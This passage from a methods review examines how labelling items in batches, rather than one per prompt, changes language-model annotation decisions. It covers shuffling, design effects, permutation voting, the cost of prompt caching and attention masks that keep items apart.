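In the screening study by Hida and colleagues, the summary score and the individual decisions sometimes moved in opposite directions. Batches of 20 changed 1.3 to 26.7 percent of the decisions made by GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, depending on the review and the model.

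Hida and colleagues scored the results with F2, which suits screening because it penalises a missed paper more than an unnecessary one:

F2 = 5TP / (5TP + 4FN + FP)

TP is the number of relevant papers the model included, FN the number it missed, and FP the number of irrelevant papers it included. The table shows how batching changed the share of papers included, in percentage points, along with Llama's F2.

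| Papers in the review | Share that belonged | Inclusion rate, Llama | Inclusion rate, GPT-5-mini | F2, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,812 | 2.9% | +7.8 | −0.7 | −0.092 |
| 2,048 | 3.5% | +4.3 | +0.6 | +0.096 |
| 1,527 | 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.3 | −0.034 |
| 955 | 17.4% | +10.5 | +6.0 | +0.043 |
| 300 | 53.0% | −25.3 | −11.0 | −0.101 |

The second review, about the quality of code comments, had the largest gain. Llama's F2 rose from 0.37 to 0.46, even though only 29 decisions improved and 85 got worse. The model switched 101 papers from exclude to include, and 29 of those belonged in the review. In the other 13 changes, it excluded relevant papers that it had included when it saw them alone.

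Llama therefore found a net 16 more relevant papers but also accepted 72 more irrelevant ones, and plain accuracy fell by 2.7 points. This may be a good tradeoff for a review team, since people can discard irrelevant papers later but may never see a relevant one that the model has rejected. F2 is designed to reward that tradeoff, but it doesn't show that 13 relevant papers were no longer found.

In the review where about half the papers belonged, batching changed 26.7 percent of Llama's decisions and lowered its inclusion rate by 25.3 points. Nearly all the changes must therefore have gone from include to exclude, so the shift was systematic rather than random. In the other four reviews, batching made Llama more inclusive. Hida and colleagues suggest that batching may move the model's inclusion rate towards the middle. This is only a possibility, because just one review was balanced and GPT-5-mini's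 inclusion rate did not shift in a consistent direction in the reviews where few papers belonged.

Averaging over reviews would hide most of the changes in individual reviews. Llama's median change in F2 was −0.034, which Hida and colleagues describe as close to zero, but the individual changes ranged from −0.101 to +0.096. The study used only one arrangement of the batches, so another shuffle might give different figures for each review.

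### When is accuracy enough?

A researcher who wants to know what share of a million comments is harmful doesn't need every label to be stable. The estimate equals the true share, plus the share of comments wrongly flagged, minus the share wrongly passed. If batching moves errors from some comments to others without changing the difference between those two error shares, the estimate stays the same.

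Accuracy alone doesn't show whether false alarms and misses cancel out. With 200 errors in 1,000 comments, the estimated share of comments with the label is exactly right if 100 are false alarms and 100 are misses, but 20 percentage points too high if all 200 are false alarms. A check on labelled data should therefore count the two kinds of error separately within each group that the researcher plans to compare.

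Group comparisons can change even when the overall score looks good. In an earlier run of the harm task, Xie and Alanwar found that Gemma's AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.83 with batching. When Gemma labelled comments one at a time, it flagged 58 percent of those aimed at a race and 44 percent of those aimed at a religion, a gap of 14 points. In batches it flagged 35 and 30 percent, a gap of 5 points. These estimates come from a few hundred comments per group and have no confidence intervals, but researchers studying which groups online abuse targets could reach different conclusions depending on which labels they used.

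For decisions about individuals, accuracy is enough only when it is so high that few decisions could differ between runs. If the 1,000 items in the worked example were students' answers, 140 students would get a different result depending on the run. Both runs are equally good on average, and human graders disagree too. These points are a fair defence of the grading as a whole, but they don't justify failing a particular student. If that student appealed and the answer went into a new batch, the grade might change because of the other answers in the prompt.

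Xie and Alanwar recommend measuring the problem directly by labelling the same items in two random partitions and counting the decisions that differ. Unlike an accuracy check, this needs no human labels.

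## What does a single random shuffle fix, and what does it leave?

Putting items in random order removes the systematic relationship between an item's kind and its position in the batch. The model's labelling may still drift through the batch, but the drift no longer systematically affects one kind of item more than another, so it tends to cancel out in comparisons over many items.

Suppose a researcher compares two groups of comments by having a model label them yes or no in batches of 20. Each batch lists ten comments from group A and then ten from group B. In both groups, 30 percent of comments should be labeled yes. The model labels 33 percent of comments yes in the first half of a batch and 27 percent in the second, whichever group they come from.

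| Order of the comments | Yeses, group A | Yeses, group B | False gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by group | 33% | 27% | 6 points |
| Shuffled, on average | 30% | 30% | none |

More data makes the false gap in the sorted file look more like a real finding. The gap is 2.9 times its standard error with 1,000 comments per group and more than nine times with 10,000.

In general, let d(s) be the amount by which slot s raises the chance of a yes, and let a(s) and b(s) be the shares of group A and group B that land in that slot. The false gap is the sum over all slots of

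d(s) × (a(s) − b(s))

Shuffling doesn't change d(s), but it makes a(s) and b(s) equal on average. We therefore don't need to know the size of the drift or its direction, which varies by model and task. In any one shuffle, slightly more of one group will land in the first half by chance. With 1,000 comments per group, this typically leaves a false gap of about 0.13 points, compared with about 2 points of ordinary sampling error.

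Survey researchers have long shuffled their questions, because order affects people's answers too. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains that randomising the order of questions spreads order effects evenly over the questions but doesn't eliminate them. In a December 2008 Pew poll, 88 percent of people who had just rated President Bush said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78 percent of those who hadn't. If half the sample had rated Bush first, the overall figure would have been about 83 percent. Random order makes comparisons fair, but the average still includes the effect of context.

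### What one shuffle leaves

A single shuffle leaves individual labels as unstable as before. Xie and Alanwar compared random partitions, each of which is a shuffle of the whole dataset, and 14.8 percent of harm and grading decisions still differed between them.

Shuffling also leaves any shift that affects every slot. Gemma-4-E4B flagged 49 percent of comments as harmful when it saw them alone and 31 percent in random batches. Labelling more comments in random batches would only make the estimate of the 31 percent more precise. On the harm and grading tasks, 3.5 to 10.2 percent of items got the same decision in all three random partitions and the opposite decision when labelled alone. Some of these differences are due to chance. After allowing for that, Xie and Alanwar calculate that the usual batched decision differs from the single-item one for at least 0.4 to 7.1 percent of items, depending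 on the model and task. In two of the ten combinations, this minimum isn't clearly above zero.

Shuffling gives both groups the same slots, but a slot may affect the two groups' labels differently. Suppose the model labels 30 percent of group B's items yes in the first half of a batch and 24 percent in the second, while group A stays at 30 percent throughout. After a shuffle, group B averages 27 percent, which leaves a false gap of 3 points. Batching can also affect one kind of item more than another at every slot. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, point out that even a model with 95 percent accuracy can bias a result if its errors are related to the variables under study.

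A shuffle can't restore a model's ability to tell items apart, either. In the earlier example of a long batch, a true gap of 20 points between two groups shrank to 16 points near the start and 4 near the end. If half the items fall in each part, shuffling makes the comparison fair but gives a gap of 10 points, half the true size.

### Errors shared within a prompt

Labels from the same prompt are not fully independent. One batch may turn out harsh and another lenient, which moves many labels together. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of the labels' variance that lies between batches instead of within them. With k items per batch, the variance of the overall share of yeses is larger than it would be for independent labels by a factor called the design effect:

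1 + (k − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would be equally informative. The table gives the design effect for 2,000 items, with the effective sample size in brackets.

| Items per batch | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 (1,923) | 1.20 (1,667) | 1.40 (1,429) |
| 25 | 1.24 (1,613) | 2.20 (909) | 3.40 (588) |
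| 100 | 1.99 (1,005) | 5.95 (336) | 10.90 (183) |

Even a small correlation ρ matters when batches are long. *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), which proposes having models reason about related questions together, notes that the effective size of a single batch cannot exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.05, one batch counts as fewer than 20 independent items, however long it is.

Confidence intervals widen with the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to several texts by the same person. In its example, a design effect of 1.5 widens the interval by about 22.5 percent. A design effect of 2.2 would widen it by 48 percent.

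The correlation can be large when outputs share a prompt. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, found a ρ of 0.258 with an average of 20 observations per prompt. The design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 observations were equivalent to 407 independent ones. But the observations for each prompt were separate answers to it, and these are probably more alike than labels for 20 randomly chosen comments.

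The closest evidence for batched labels comes from Xie and Alanwar. Accounting for items that shared a prompt changed the standard errors of their estimates of the effect of membership by a factor of 0.90 to 1.19, a design effect of at most 1.4. That is mild for batches of 25, though the result might differ for the share of yes labels.

Researchers can estimate ρ from their own labels if they shuffled the dataset before splitting it. With 30 percent yeses and 25 items per batch, the share of yeses per batch would have a standard deviation of 9.2 points if the labels were independent. If the actual standard deviation is 13.6 points, the variance is 2.2 times as large as expected, which implies a ρ of 0.05. With 80 batches, this ratio has a margin of error of about 30 percent, so the check misses small correlations. Clustered standard errors, which most statistical software offers, account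 for the correlation without a separate estimate of ρ.

Comparing groups within the same batches avoids much of this loss of precision. If the model labels everything in a batch harshly, both groups' rates fall and the difference between them changes little. *Who Gets Named* relies on this when it compares models that answered the same prompts, and warns that applying the design effect to that comparison would correct in the wrong direction. The benefit disappears if each batch contains only one group.

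### Shuffle before splitting

Shuffling items only within each batch doesn't change which items share a batch. If the file lists all of group A before group B, nearly every batch still holds a single group. This can bias a comparison of the groups if the model judges items partly against their neighbours.

Suppose the true rates are 40 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, and the model pulls each batch's rate halfway towards 30 percent. Batches containing only one group then give 35 percent for A and 25 percent for B, whatever the order within them. If the researcher shuffles the whole dataset first, most batches already have a true rate near 30 percent, so the pull changes them little.

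In an experiment by Frohmann and colleagues, Qwen3-4B graded each query's 100 passages across five prompts. The passages were in search order, so the first prompt held the strongest candidates and the last held the weakest. The researchers suggest that the same grade then means different things in different prompts, which makes the ranking worse when the five sets of grades are merged. They measured the merged ranking with nDCG@10, which rewards putting the most relevant passages at the top of the first ten and has a maximum of 1.

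| Arrangement of the 100 passages | nDCG@10, mean of 18 collections |
|---|---|
| Search order | 0.370 |
| Search order reversed | 0.347 |
| Random order | 0.415 |
| Dealt out to the five prompts in turn | 0.422 |

Reversing the list didn't help, because it keeps the same 20 passages together. Both methods that mixed strong and weak passages helped. The last method deals out the passages one at a time across the prompts, so that each prompt gets a similar range of search ranks. But dealing didn't make individual decisions more stable. When the researchers reshuffled the passages, the sets that passed a threshold overlapped by 0.443 with dealing and 0.439 without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

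### Rotation and balanced designs

Rotation moves every item in a batch along one slot in each new run, and the last item returns to the front. After 25 runs, each item in a batch of 25 has been in every slot once. This takes 25 times as much computation as a single run, and it barely changes the order of neighbouring items, since each item follows the same neighbour in 24 of the 25 runs. Random orders vary both an item's slot and the order of its neighbours, and the order of the neighbours causes more flips than the slot does.

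A design with fewer model calls labels each batch once and alternates which group comes first. In the opening example, both groups would then average exactly 30 percent. But keeping each group in a block can exaggerate real differences. If group A's comments are worse and the model judges comments by contrast with earlier ones, B's will look milder after A's, and A's will look harsher after B's.

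A researcher can balance slots without blocks by putting one item from group A and one from group B in each successive pair of slots and tossing a coin to decide which comes first. Without the coin toss, the groups would strictly alternate, and every B item would follow an A item.

Balancing adds little when drift is modest. It removes the false gap that random order leaves by chance, but in the opening example that gap is about 7 percent of the sampling error, whatever the size of the dataset. If the drift were five times as large, the gap would be about a third of the sampling error. Balancing also requires knowing each item's group in advance, so a plain shuffle is the simpler default.

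The rating scale should stay in order even when the items are shuffled. Pew Research Center generally doesn't randomise answers that run from "excellent" to "poor", because their order helps people answer. It does sometimes reverse the scale for half the sample. A prompt that defines harm levels from 0 to 4 can likewise list them in order.

### When the original order is useful

Shuffling can lower accuracy if the original order contains clues to the right answer. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to pick the most relevant passage from a list. Shuffling the passages lowered GPT-4o mini's F1, which combines precision and recall, from 0.48 to 0.43, and GPT-4o's by slightly less. The models gave one answer per list instead of labeling each passage. The study doesn't establish why the original order worked better.

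Search results are the clearest case, because good passages tend to come first. In tests by Korikov and colleagues, shuffling 90 results in a single prompt lowered GPT-4o's ranking score on legal queries from 43.5 to 29.0, but shuffling made almost no difference when the results were split into three prompts of 30. This is consistent with the gain that Frohmann and colleagues found, because a single prompt produces no separate sets of grades to reconcile, and shuffling moves good passages towards the end of a long list, where the models judged poorly.

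Models may also be more accurate in the original order because they use the order itself instead of the texts. When Korikov and colleagues asked models to rank a list without grading each passage, the models often returned the same sequence of positions for different shuffles, so they were ranking by position alone. Ranking by position works well when the list is already sorted, but it would ruin a study of whether search rank predicts relevance, because the labels would partly reflect the rank.

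Sometimes an item makes no sense without the one before it. The reply "same to you" may be friendly or hostile depending on the comment it answers. Reviewers can include the earlier comment in the item as context and then shuffle. Separate reports of the same medical trial can likewise form one item if the reviewers' rules treat them as a unit.

### Shuffling in practice

Every item needs a permanent ID before the shuffle, so that labels can return to the right rows afterwards. The prompt itself can use short neutral keys such as 1 to 25, since an ID that contains a date or a group name could influence the model. Asking for labels with keys is also safer than asking for a plain list, where one missing label can shift all those after it to the wrong items. A useful record has one row for each time the model labels an item:

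```
item_id   run   batch   slot   label
c-48213   1     17      4      2
c-48213   2     3       19     1
```

With these columns, a researcher can check for drift, cluster the standard errors by batch and count flips. The record should also include the random seed, the number that lets software reproduce a shuffle. Pipal and colleagues, for example, report using seed 42. Saving the order itself is safer than relying on the seed, because another program may produce a different order from the same seed.

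Researchers should also choose the seed before they see any results, because otherwise they could try shuffles until one gives the finding they want. Camuffo and colleagues warn against doing this with prompts.

To measure how often decisions flip, a researcher can relabel a random subsample in newly shuffled batches of the same size. For a dataset of 10,000 items, relabelling 500 adds 5 percent to the cost. If 75 of the 500 decisions change, the flip rate is 15 percent, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, or somewhat more if items in the same batch flip together. Since both orders are random, about as many decisions should change from yes to no as from no to yes. A split more uneven than about 46 to 29 suggests that something else changed between the runs, such as the model version.

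Rerunning a few batches unchanged shows how much of the flip rate is random variation in the model's output. These reruns can't replace the second shuffle, because each item keeps the same neighbours in the same order. The protocol by Camuffo and colleagues, which recommends at least three wordings and ten samples of each for a single label, would have the same limitation in a batch, since all ten samples would use the same order.

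An overall flip rate can also hide instability in rare labels. Li (2025), in *Old Experience Helps*, had three Llama 3.1 models classify 816 biomedical papers and checked the labels with methods from survey research, including reordering the label options. Between 5 and 25 percent of labels changed. In the rare categories, about half of the labels that matched the experts' were unreliable by these checks. The models classified papers one at a time, not in batches, but the result is still a good reason to count flips separately for each label, and to add items with rare labels to the second shuffle if a random subsample would contain only a few.

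## How much do repeated shuffles with voting recover?

After a single shuffle, each label still depends on one arbitrary order. Permutation voting takes each item's most frequent label over several orders. This can restore much of the accuracy lost in long batches, but it makes individual decisions only moderately more stable. In tests on five small models, voting over nine orders removed less than half of the label flips between partitions.

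### The BatchPrompt method

Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024), in *BatchPrompt*, proposed permutation voting for batched prompts. Their full method also asks the model how sure it is, so that easy items can stop early. It treats each batch as follows:

1. Put the items in a random order.
2. Ask the model for a label on every item, each followed by "confident" or "not confident".
3. Add the labels to a running tally for each item.
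4. Remove any item that has had the same label, marked confident, in two rounds running.
5. Shuffle the remaining items and start again, up to a fixed number of rounds.
6. Give each item the label with the most votes.

In the paper's illustration, a batch keeps all 64 items for two rounds, then shrinks to 26 in the third and 12 in the fourth. Lin and colleagues chose not to refill the batch because the remaining hard items may be easier to label in a shorter list. About 80 percent of items needed only two rounds.

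Lin and colleagues motivated the method with a rotation test on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that each come with a short passage. They rotated every batch until each item had been in every slot, then plotted accuracy by slot for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI models from 2023. Accuracy varied widely between slots, even though every slot had held the same items, and it was lower overall in batches of 32 than in batches of 16. One question was whether the Song of Songs is in the Old Testament, and its passage states outright that it is. Over five shuffles, the model answered yes in slots 1, 6 and 12 but no in slots 4 and 8, so the vote gave the right answer by three to two.

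Early stopping saves tokens but gives up some of the benefit of voting. Suppose an item gets a yes in 70 percent of orders, and the model marks every label as confident. A single round gives the less common label, no, 30 percent of the time. Stopping once two labels in a row match lowers that to about 19 percent, and voting over nine rounds lowers it to 10 percent. Models also mark labels as confident too readily. When all the worked examples in the prompt carried the word "confident", the models attached it to around 90 percent of their labels.

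### What voting did for accuracy

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with plain voting, without early stopping. In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP, it judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

| Task and batch size | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 9 rounds | Item alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, 16 | 89.1% | 89.4% | 89.1% | 89.7% | 90.6% |
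| BoolQ, 32 | 87.8% | 89.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| BoolQ, 64 | 72.8% | 76.8% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 90.6% |
| RTE, 64 | 80.7% | 85.5% | 87.7% | 88.1% | 91.4% |
| QQP, 64 | 84.7% | 86.6% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 87.2% |

Voting helped most on the tasks where batching had lowered scores the most. In batches of 64, GPT-4 lost nearly 18 points on BoolQ, and voting over nine rounds recovered 13.5 of them. On QQP it lost only 2.5 points, and voting made no clear difference.

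Small differences in the table mean little, because each task had only about 320 items (277 for RTE). On BoolQ, for example, nine rounds in batches of 32 beat single-item labelling by one question. Chance alone can easily produce a gap of 3 points between two methods if one is right and the other wrong on 8 percent of 320 items.

The effect of early stopping on accuracy is uncertain for the same reason. After seven rounds in batches of 64, it raised accuracy from 85.3 to 89.1 percent on BoolQ and from 84.7 to 87.8 percent on QQP, but lowered it from 88.5 to 84.8 percent on RTE. The reduction in token use is clearer. On BoolQ, those seven rounds took about 126,000 input tokens, a third of the 385,000 that single-item labelling took. Nine rounds without early stopping, which raised accuracy from 72.8 to 86.3 percent, would have taken about 460,000 input tokens, more than single-item labelling,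 which was also more accurate.

Voting helps only with items that the model usually gets right, because it moves every item towards the label the model gives it most often. If rounds are independent, a vote over nine of them raises a 70 percent chance of the correct label to 90 percent but lowers a 40 percent chance to 27 percent. On RTE in batches of 32, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 71.8 percent after both one round and nine, far below its 84.4 percent on single items.

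### Averaging scores over different shuffles

Korikov and colleagues averaged scores instead of counting votes. Their models graded search results from 0 to 3, and each result's final score was its mean over up to fifteen calls. They compared three ways of dividing the 90 results for each query into prompts of 30. The first method kept the search order and repeated identical prompts. The second shuffled the full list before every split, which changed both the order and which results shared a prompt. The third method split the list once and then shuffled the results within each prompt.

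The models sampled their answers with some randomness, so the same prompt could produce different grades. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Nova Pro) and the three types of query (general, Covid-related and legal).

| Arrangement | 1 call | 15 calls |
|---|---|---|
| One passage per prompt | 35 | 43 |
| 30 per prompt, search order | 34 | 46 |
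| 30 per prompt, shuffled before splitting | 34 | 50 |
| 30 per prompt, shuffled within batches | 34 | 50 |
| 90 per prompt, search order | 27 | 40 |
| 90 per prompt, shuffled | 26 | 45 |

With one call, batches of 30 were slightly worse than single passages, and shuffling didn't help. When both received fifteen calls, the batches were clearly better. Much of the gain came from repetition rather than shuffling, since repeating identical prompts raised the score from 34 to 46. Averaging reduces the randomness of sampling. It also gives finer scores, because one call can produce only four grades while the mean of fifteen calls can take 46 values. Reshuffling before each call added about 4 more points.

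A single shuffled pass sometimes did worse than the original order. On the general queries, with a shorter list of 30 results in one prompt, one shuffle lowered GPT-4o's score from 46 to 37. After fifteen calls, the shuffled prompts scored 58, compared with 55 for the fixed order and 52 for single passages.

Shuffling before splitting gave slightly better rankings. With lists of 90 results, fifteen calls made this way beat fifteen single-passage calls in eight of the nine combinations of model and collection. The exception was Claude 3 Sonnet on legal queries, which scored 41.3 with shuffling and 43.5 with single-passage calls. Nova Pro had the largest gain on those queries, from 42.9 to 49.8.

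With these batches, fifteen rounds over 90 passages take 45 calls, half as many as one call per passage, but the model reads every passage fifteen times. The Covid passages averaged about 270 words, more than the grading instructions, so the fifteen rounds use roughly ten times as many input tokens as labeling each passage once in its own call.

Huang and colleagues likewise found that methods that average over changes in batch and order could rank documents substantially better than methods that don't, with the same amount of computation. But a better average score doesn't show that a second set of shuffles would lead to the same decisions.

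### How many flips survive a vote?

Xie and Alanwar tested this on the harm and grading tasks. They randomly divided each dataset into batches of 25 in two different ways, and the five small models labelled every batch in nine different orders. They then took a majority vote on each item within each partition and counted the items on which the two votes differed. Since an item had different neighbours in the two partitions, this count measures how much the final decision still depends on how the dataset was divided.

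| Orders per batch | Decisions that differ, mean | Flips left, range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 71–76% |
| 5 | 9.3% | 60–69% |
| 9 | 8.1% | 52–60% |

The ranges cover the ten combinations of model and task. The first two extra orders removed 3.9 points of disagreement, the next two removed 1.4, and the last four removed only 1.2. After nine orders, about one decision in twelve still depended on the partition. In Xie and Alanwar's threshold model, the limit is 4.5 to 8.9 percent of items, however many orders the vote covers.

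The same pattern appears when models score search passages. Frohmann and colleagues averaged Qwen3-4B's scores over ten shuffles. The sets of passages kept by a threshold overlapped by 0.707 between these averages, compared with 0.439 between single shuffles. Ten passes made this small model about as stable as GPT-5.4 was with one. Ranking quality also rose, from 0.370 to 0.465.

Other decisions in their tests remained less stable. When a second model answered questions from the five highest-scoring passages, its answers differed in 15.7 percent of comparisons, down from 22.1 percent. When the scores determined the preferred and rejected responses used to train another model, the chosen pair changed in 64 percent of comparisons, down from 88 percent. The next section compares averaging with training a model to ignore order.

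### Why more votes help so little

Shuffling a batch never changes which items are in it. Even in a vote over all 24 orders of comments A, B, C and D, the model always judges C alongside A, B and D.

If an item's label depends heavily on its neighbours, more votes can increase the disagreement between two batches. Suppose C gets a yes in 70 percent of the orders of one batch and in 30 percent of the orders of another. With one order of each, the two batches disagree about C 58 percent of the time. With nine votes in each, the majority is yes 90 percent of the time in the first batch and no 90 percent of the time in the second, so they disagree 82 percent of the time. Voting still reduces the overall flip rate because most items don't behave this way.

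The rest of the explanation concerns how slowly averaging works. Let V be the variance that membership contributes to an item's hidden score, and W the variance from everything a permutation changes. Averaging the score over m orders leaves a context variance of

V + W/m

In the voting runs, V averaged about 17 percent of the total variance and W about 83 percent. Voting over nine orders therefore leaves 0.17 + 0.83/9, or 26 percent, of the original variance. Because flips grow with the square root of the variance, about 51 percent of them remain. With unlimited orders, only the 17 percent of variance due to membership would remain, leaving about 41 percent of the flips.

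Majority voting reduces flips even more slowly, because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold. If the probability of a yes is 0.9 in one order and 0.45 in two others, the average is 0.6, a yes, but the vote is two to one for no. Under the threshold model, if membership had no effect, nine votes would leave 42 to 45 percent of flips, and averaging nine scores would leave 34 to 37 percent.

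Averaging the models' probabilities keeps the margins that voting discards, but it helped little. When Xie and Alanwar averaged the probabilities for each level over nine orders, 49 to 60 percent of flips remained, almost the same range as with votes. Both methods keep the same items together in each batch, so better averaging can't remove the effect of that grouping.

### Voting over different batches

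Reshuffling the whole dataset before every round changes which items share a batch as well as their order, and takes no more computation. In Xie and Alanwar's main experiment, two votes, each over three different batches, disagreed on an average of 9.7 percent of harm and grading decisions. In the later runs, votes over three orders of one batch disagreed on 10.7 percent. This small difference should grow with more rounds, because batch membership no longer sets a lower limit on disagreement. Under the threshold model, votes over nine independent batches would leave 42 to 45 percent of flips, while votes over nine orders of one batch left a measured 52 to 60 percent.

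For most datasets, this makes a fresh partition in each round a better choice than repeated shuffles within fixed batches. Fresh partitions were also more accurate for search passages, but only slightly.

Even so, majority votes over many batches don't converge on the labels that items get alone. Xie and Alanwar split the items into random batches fifteen times and compared each item's majority label with the one it got alone. The two labels differed on 8.4 to 17.8 percent of items, depending on the model and task, with an average of 12.6 percent. Labels from a single batch differed on 16.0 percent, so voting over fifteen rounds removed only about a fifth of the disagreement. Going from nine rounds to fifteen changed the figures by at most 0.7 points, so more rounds would hardly help.

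Part of the remaining difference is a general shift towards more or fewer yeses. Xie and Alanwar adjusted the threshold in each partition so that the batches gave as many yeses as single-item labelling. This reduced the disagreement only from 12.6 to 10.4 percent. For Gemma-4-E4B and Granite on the harm task, which flagged far fewer comments in batches, the adjustment removed about half of the disagreement. In the other combinations, most of the disagreement was specific to individual items, so changing the threshold couldn't correct it.

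An earlier experiment on 144 borderline Chinese comments gives a similar result. Xie and Alanwar averaged each comment's label probabilities over six batches, placing it in three slots with each of two sets of neighbours. For the commercial model Jev 1.13 and three of the open models, 10 to 24 percent of decisions still differed from those the model made when it labelled each comment alone.

### Are single-item labels the right standard?

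When the majority label from repeated batches differs from the single-item label, the majority label may be correct. Xie and Alanwar compared both labels with the human labels on the items where the single-item label differed from the majority of fifteen batches. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the majority was right more often than the single-item label, and in one of these it was right for 83 percent of the items. In the other six, the single-item label was right at least as often as the majority.

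A prompt with one item doesn't seem to be an especially neutral context either. With the thresholds adjusted, single-item decisions differed from the majority decision of thirteen batches on 10.4 percent of items. Decisions from one further random batch differed from such a majority about as often, on 11.0 percent of items, although individual combinations varied by several points in either direction.

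The wording of the single-item prompt also affects the measured disagreement. When Xie and Alanwar reworded that prompt, the disagreement between its labels and the fifteen-batch majority changed by −4.5 to +1.7 points, depending on the combination, but the average barely changed. Anyone who treats the labels from one wording as the truth would therefore mistake some effects of wording for effects of batching.

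The main advantage of labeling items one at a time is that an item's label can't depend on which other items share its prompt. This matters for decisions about individuals, even if the majority vote across shuffled batches is equally accurate. If a research dataset has human labels, it makes more sense to compare both methods with those labels than to assume either is correct.

### Better accuracy with unstable decisions

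Because of the square-root law, voting can recover most of the lost accuracy while leaving about half of the flips. In the earlier example, context accounted for 10 percent of the variance, which lowered accuracy by one point and changed 12.2 percent of decisions. If membership again accounts for 17 percent of the context variance, averaging nine orders of each batch recovers nearly three-quarters of the lost point, but 6.4 percent of decisions still differ between two batches.

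The experiments also differed in how much accuracy batching had taken away before voting. GPT-4 was often wrong in long batches on questions it could answer alone, so there was a large loss to recover. On the harm and grading tasks, batching had changed overall accuracy little, and the remaining problem was mostly disagreement over ambiguous items. Newer models are closer to the second case. Most of the models in the tweet study lost little accuracy in batches of 100, so voting has little to recover. It is unknown whether voting would make such models' decisions more stable, because the direct tests of flips after voting used models of 4 to 9 billion parameters.

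### The cost of each round

Every round sends the whole batch again, so m rounds without early stopping multiply the earlier cost per item by m:

m × (S/k + L)

The table uses the earlier example, with S = 1,500 tokens of instructions, k = 25 items per batch, and L = 100 or 1,000 tokens per item.

| Rounds | Input tokens per item, L = 100 | Input tokens per item, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 1,060 |
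| 3 | 480 | 3,180 |
| 5 | 800 | 5,300 |
| 9 | 1,440 | 9,540 |
| Item alone | 1,600 | 2,500 |

For short items, three rounds cost less than a third as much as single-item labelling, and ten rounds cost the same. For long items, voting becomes more expensive than single-item labelling at the third round. Output costs rise with every round because the model writes every label again. These figures ignore discounts on repeated instructions, which lower the cost of single-item prompts most.

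Nine rounds are hard to justify for stability alone. Even with short items, they use 90 percent of the input tokens of single-item labelling and leave more than half of the flips between partitions. Three rounds are easier to defend when the instructions are long, the items are short and the aim is to improve accuracy in a long batch. Plain voting rounds can run at the same time, but with early stopping each round has to finish before the items for the next one can be chosen.

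## Can the dependence be removed instead of averaged?

Voting leaves much of the dependence in place because every vote still comes from a prompt full of other items. Users can address the cause directly in three ways. They can label each item in its own prompt and pay a reduced price for the repeated instructions, change the model's attention so that items in the same prompt can't affect one another, or train the model to give an item the same label in every order. Separate prompts and full isolation make each label independent of the other items, apart from rounding, whereas training only reduces the dependence.

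### One item per prompt, with cached instructions

Xie and Alanwar recommend labelling ambiguous items one per prompt and recovering most of the cost by caching the instructions. Because of the causal mask, the instructions have the same internal representations whichever item follows. A provider can therefore compute them once, store them, and charge less for the instructions when later requests reuse them.

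Let c be the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. In full-price input tokens, labelling one item then costs

cS + L

compared with S/k + L in a batch of k items. The two are equal when k = 1/c. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, single-item labelling costs as much as uncached batches of ten, however long the instructions and the items are. The table uses this price and the earlier example of 1,500 tokens of instructions.

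| Method | Tokens per item, L = 100 | Tokens per item, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One item per prompt, no cache | 1,600 | 2,500 |
| Batches of 5, no cache | 400 | 1,300 |
| One item per prompt, cached | 250 | 1,150 |
| Batches of 25, no cache | 160 | 1,060 |
| Batches of 25, cached | 106 | 1,006 |

For short items, caching alone saves 1,350 tokens per item, compared with 1,440 for batches of 25. In the earlier example of 100,000 short items at $5 per million tokens, caching lowers the cost of labelling items one at a time from $800 to $125, compared with $80 for uncached batches of 25. Three rounds of permutation voting would cost more than cached single-item labelling, even with caching.

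The comparison depends heavily on c, which varies by provider and model. A short item costs 475 tokens if cached tokens cost a quarter of the normal price and 850 if they cost half, and both are more than it costs in a batch of five. Providers may also charge extra for storing the instructions, delete them after a while, or cache only prompts above a minimum length. If the minimum were 2,000 tokens, instructions of 1,500 tokens would get no discount. Adding 500 tokens of worked examples would then lower the cost per item from 1,600 tokens to 300, if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

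The cache only helps if the instructions come first and are identical in every request, so anything that varies, such as an item's ID, has to come after them. Single-item labelling also takes 25 times as many requests as batches of 25, which may matter if the provider limits requests per minute. But the reply can be a single digit with no key, so each item uses slightly fewer output tokens.

Even labels from separate prompts aren't perfectly repeatable, because of rounding. When Frohmann and colleagues graded search passages one per prompt and changed only how the server grouped the requests, the sets of passages above the threshold overlapped by 0.98 instead of 1.

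### Masks that isolate each item

Attention masks can isolate items within a single prompt. Two recent methods use them to answer many questions about one document, Zhao and Flanigan (2026), in *Read Once, Answer Many*, and Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*. In labelling, the instructions would take the place of the document and the items would take the place of the questions. The procedure has four steps:

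1. Tag every token with 0 if it belongs to the instructions, 1 if it belongs to the first item, 2 if it belongs to the second, and so on.
2. Let a token draw on an earlier token only if the earlier token has tag 0 or the same tag.
3. Number each item's positions from the end of the instructions, as if it were the only item.
4. Generate the first token of every label in one step. Give each token its item's tag and the next position after that item's text, then repeat until all the labels are complete.

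In symbols, token q can attend to token k when k comes no later than q and

tag(k) = 0 or tag(k) = tag(q)

In the sample prompt with four comments, the label for the clown remark can then depend only on the instructions, the remark itself, and any part of that label already written. The computation is the same as if the remark were the only comment in the prompt.

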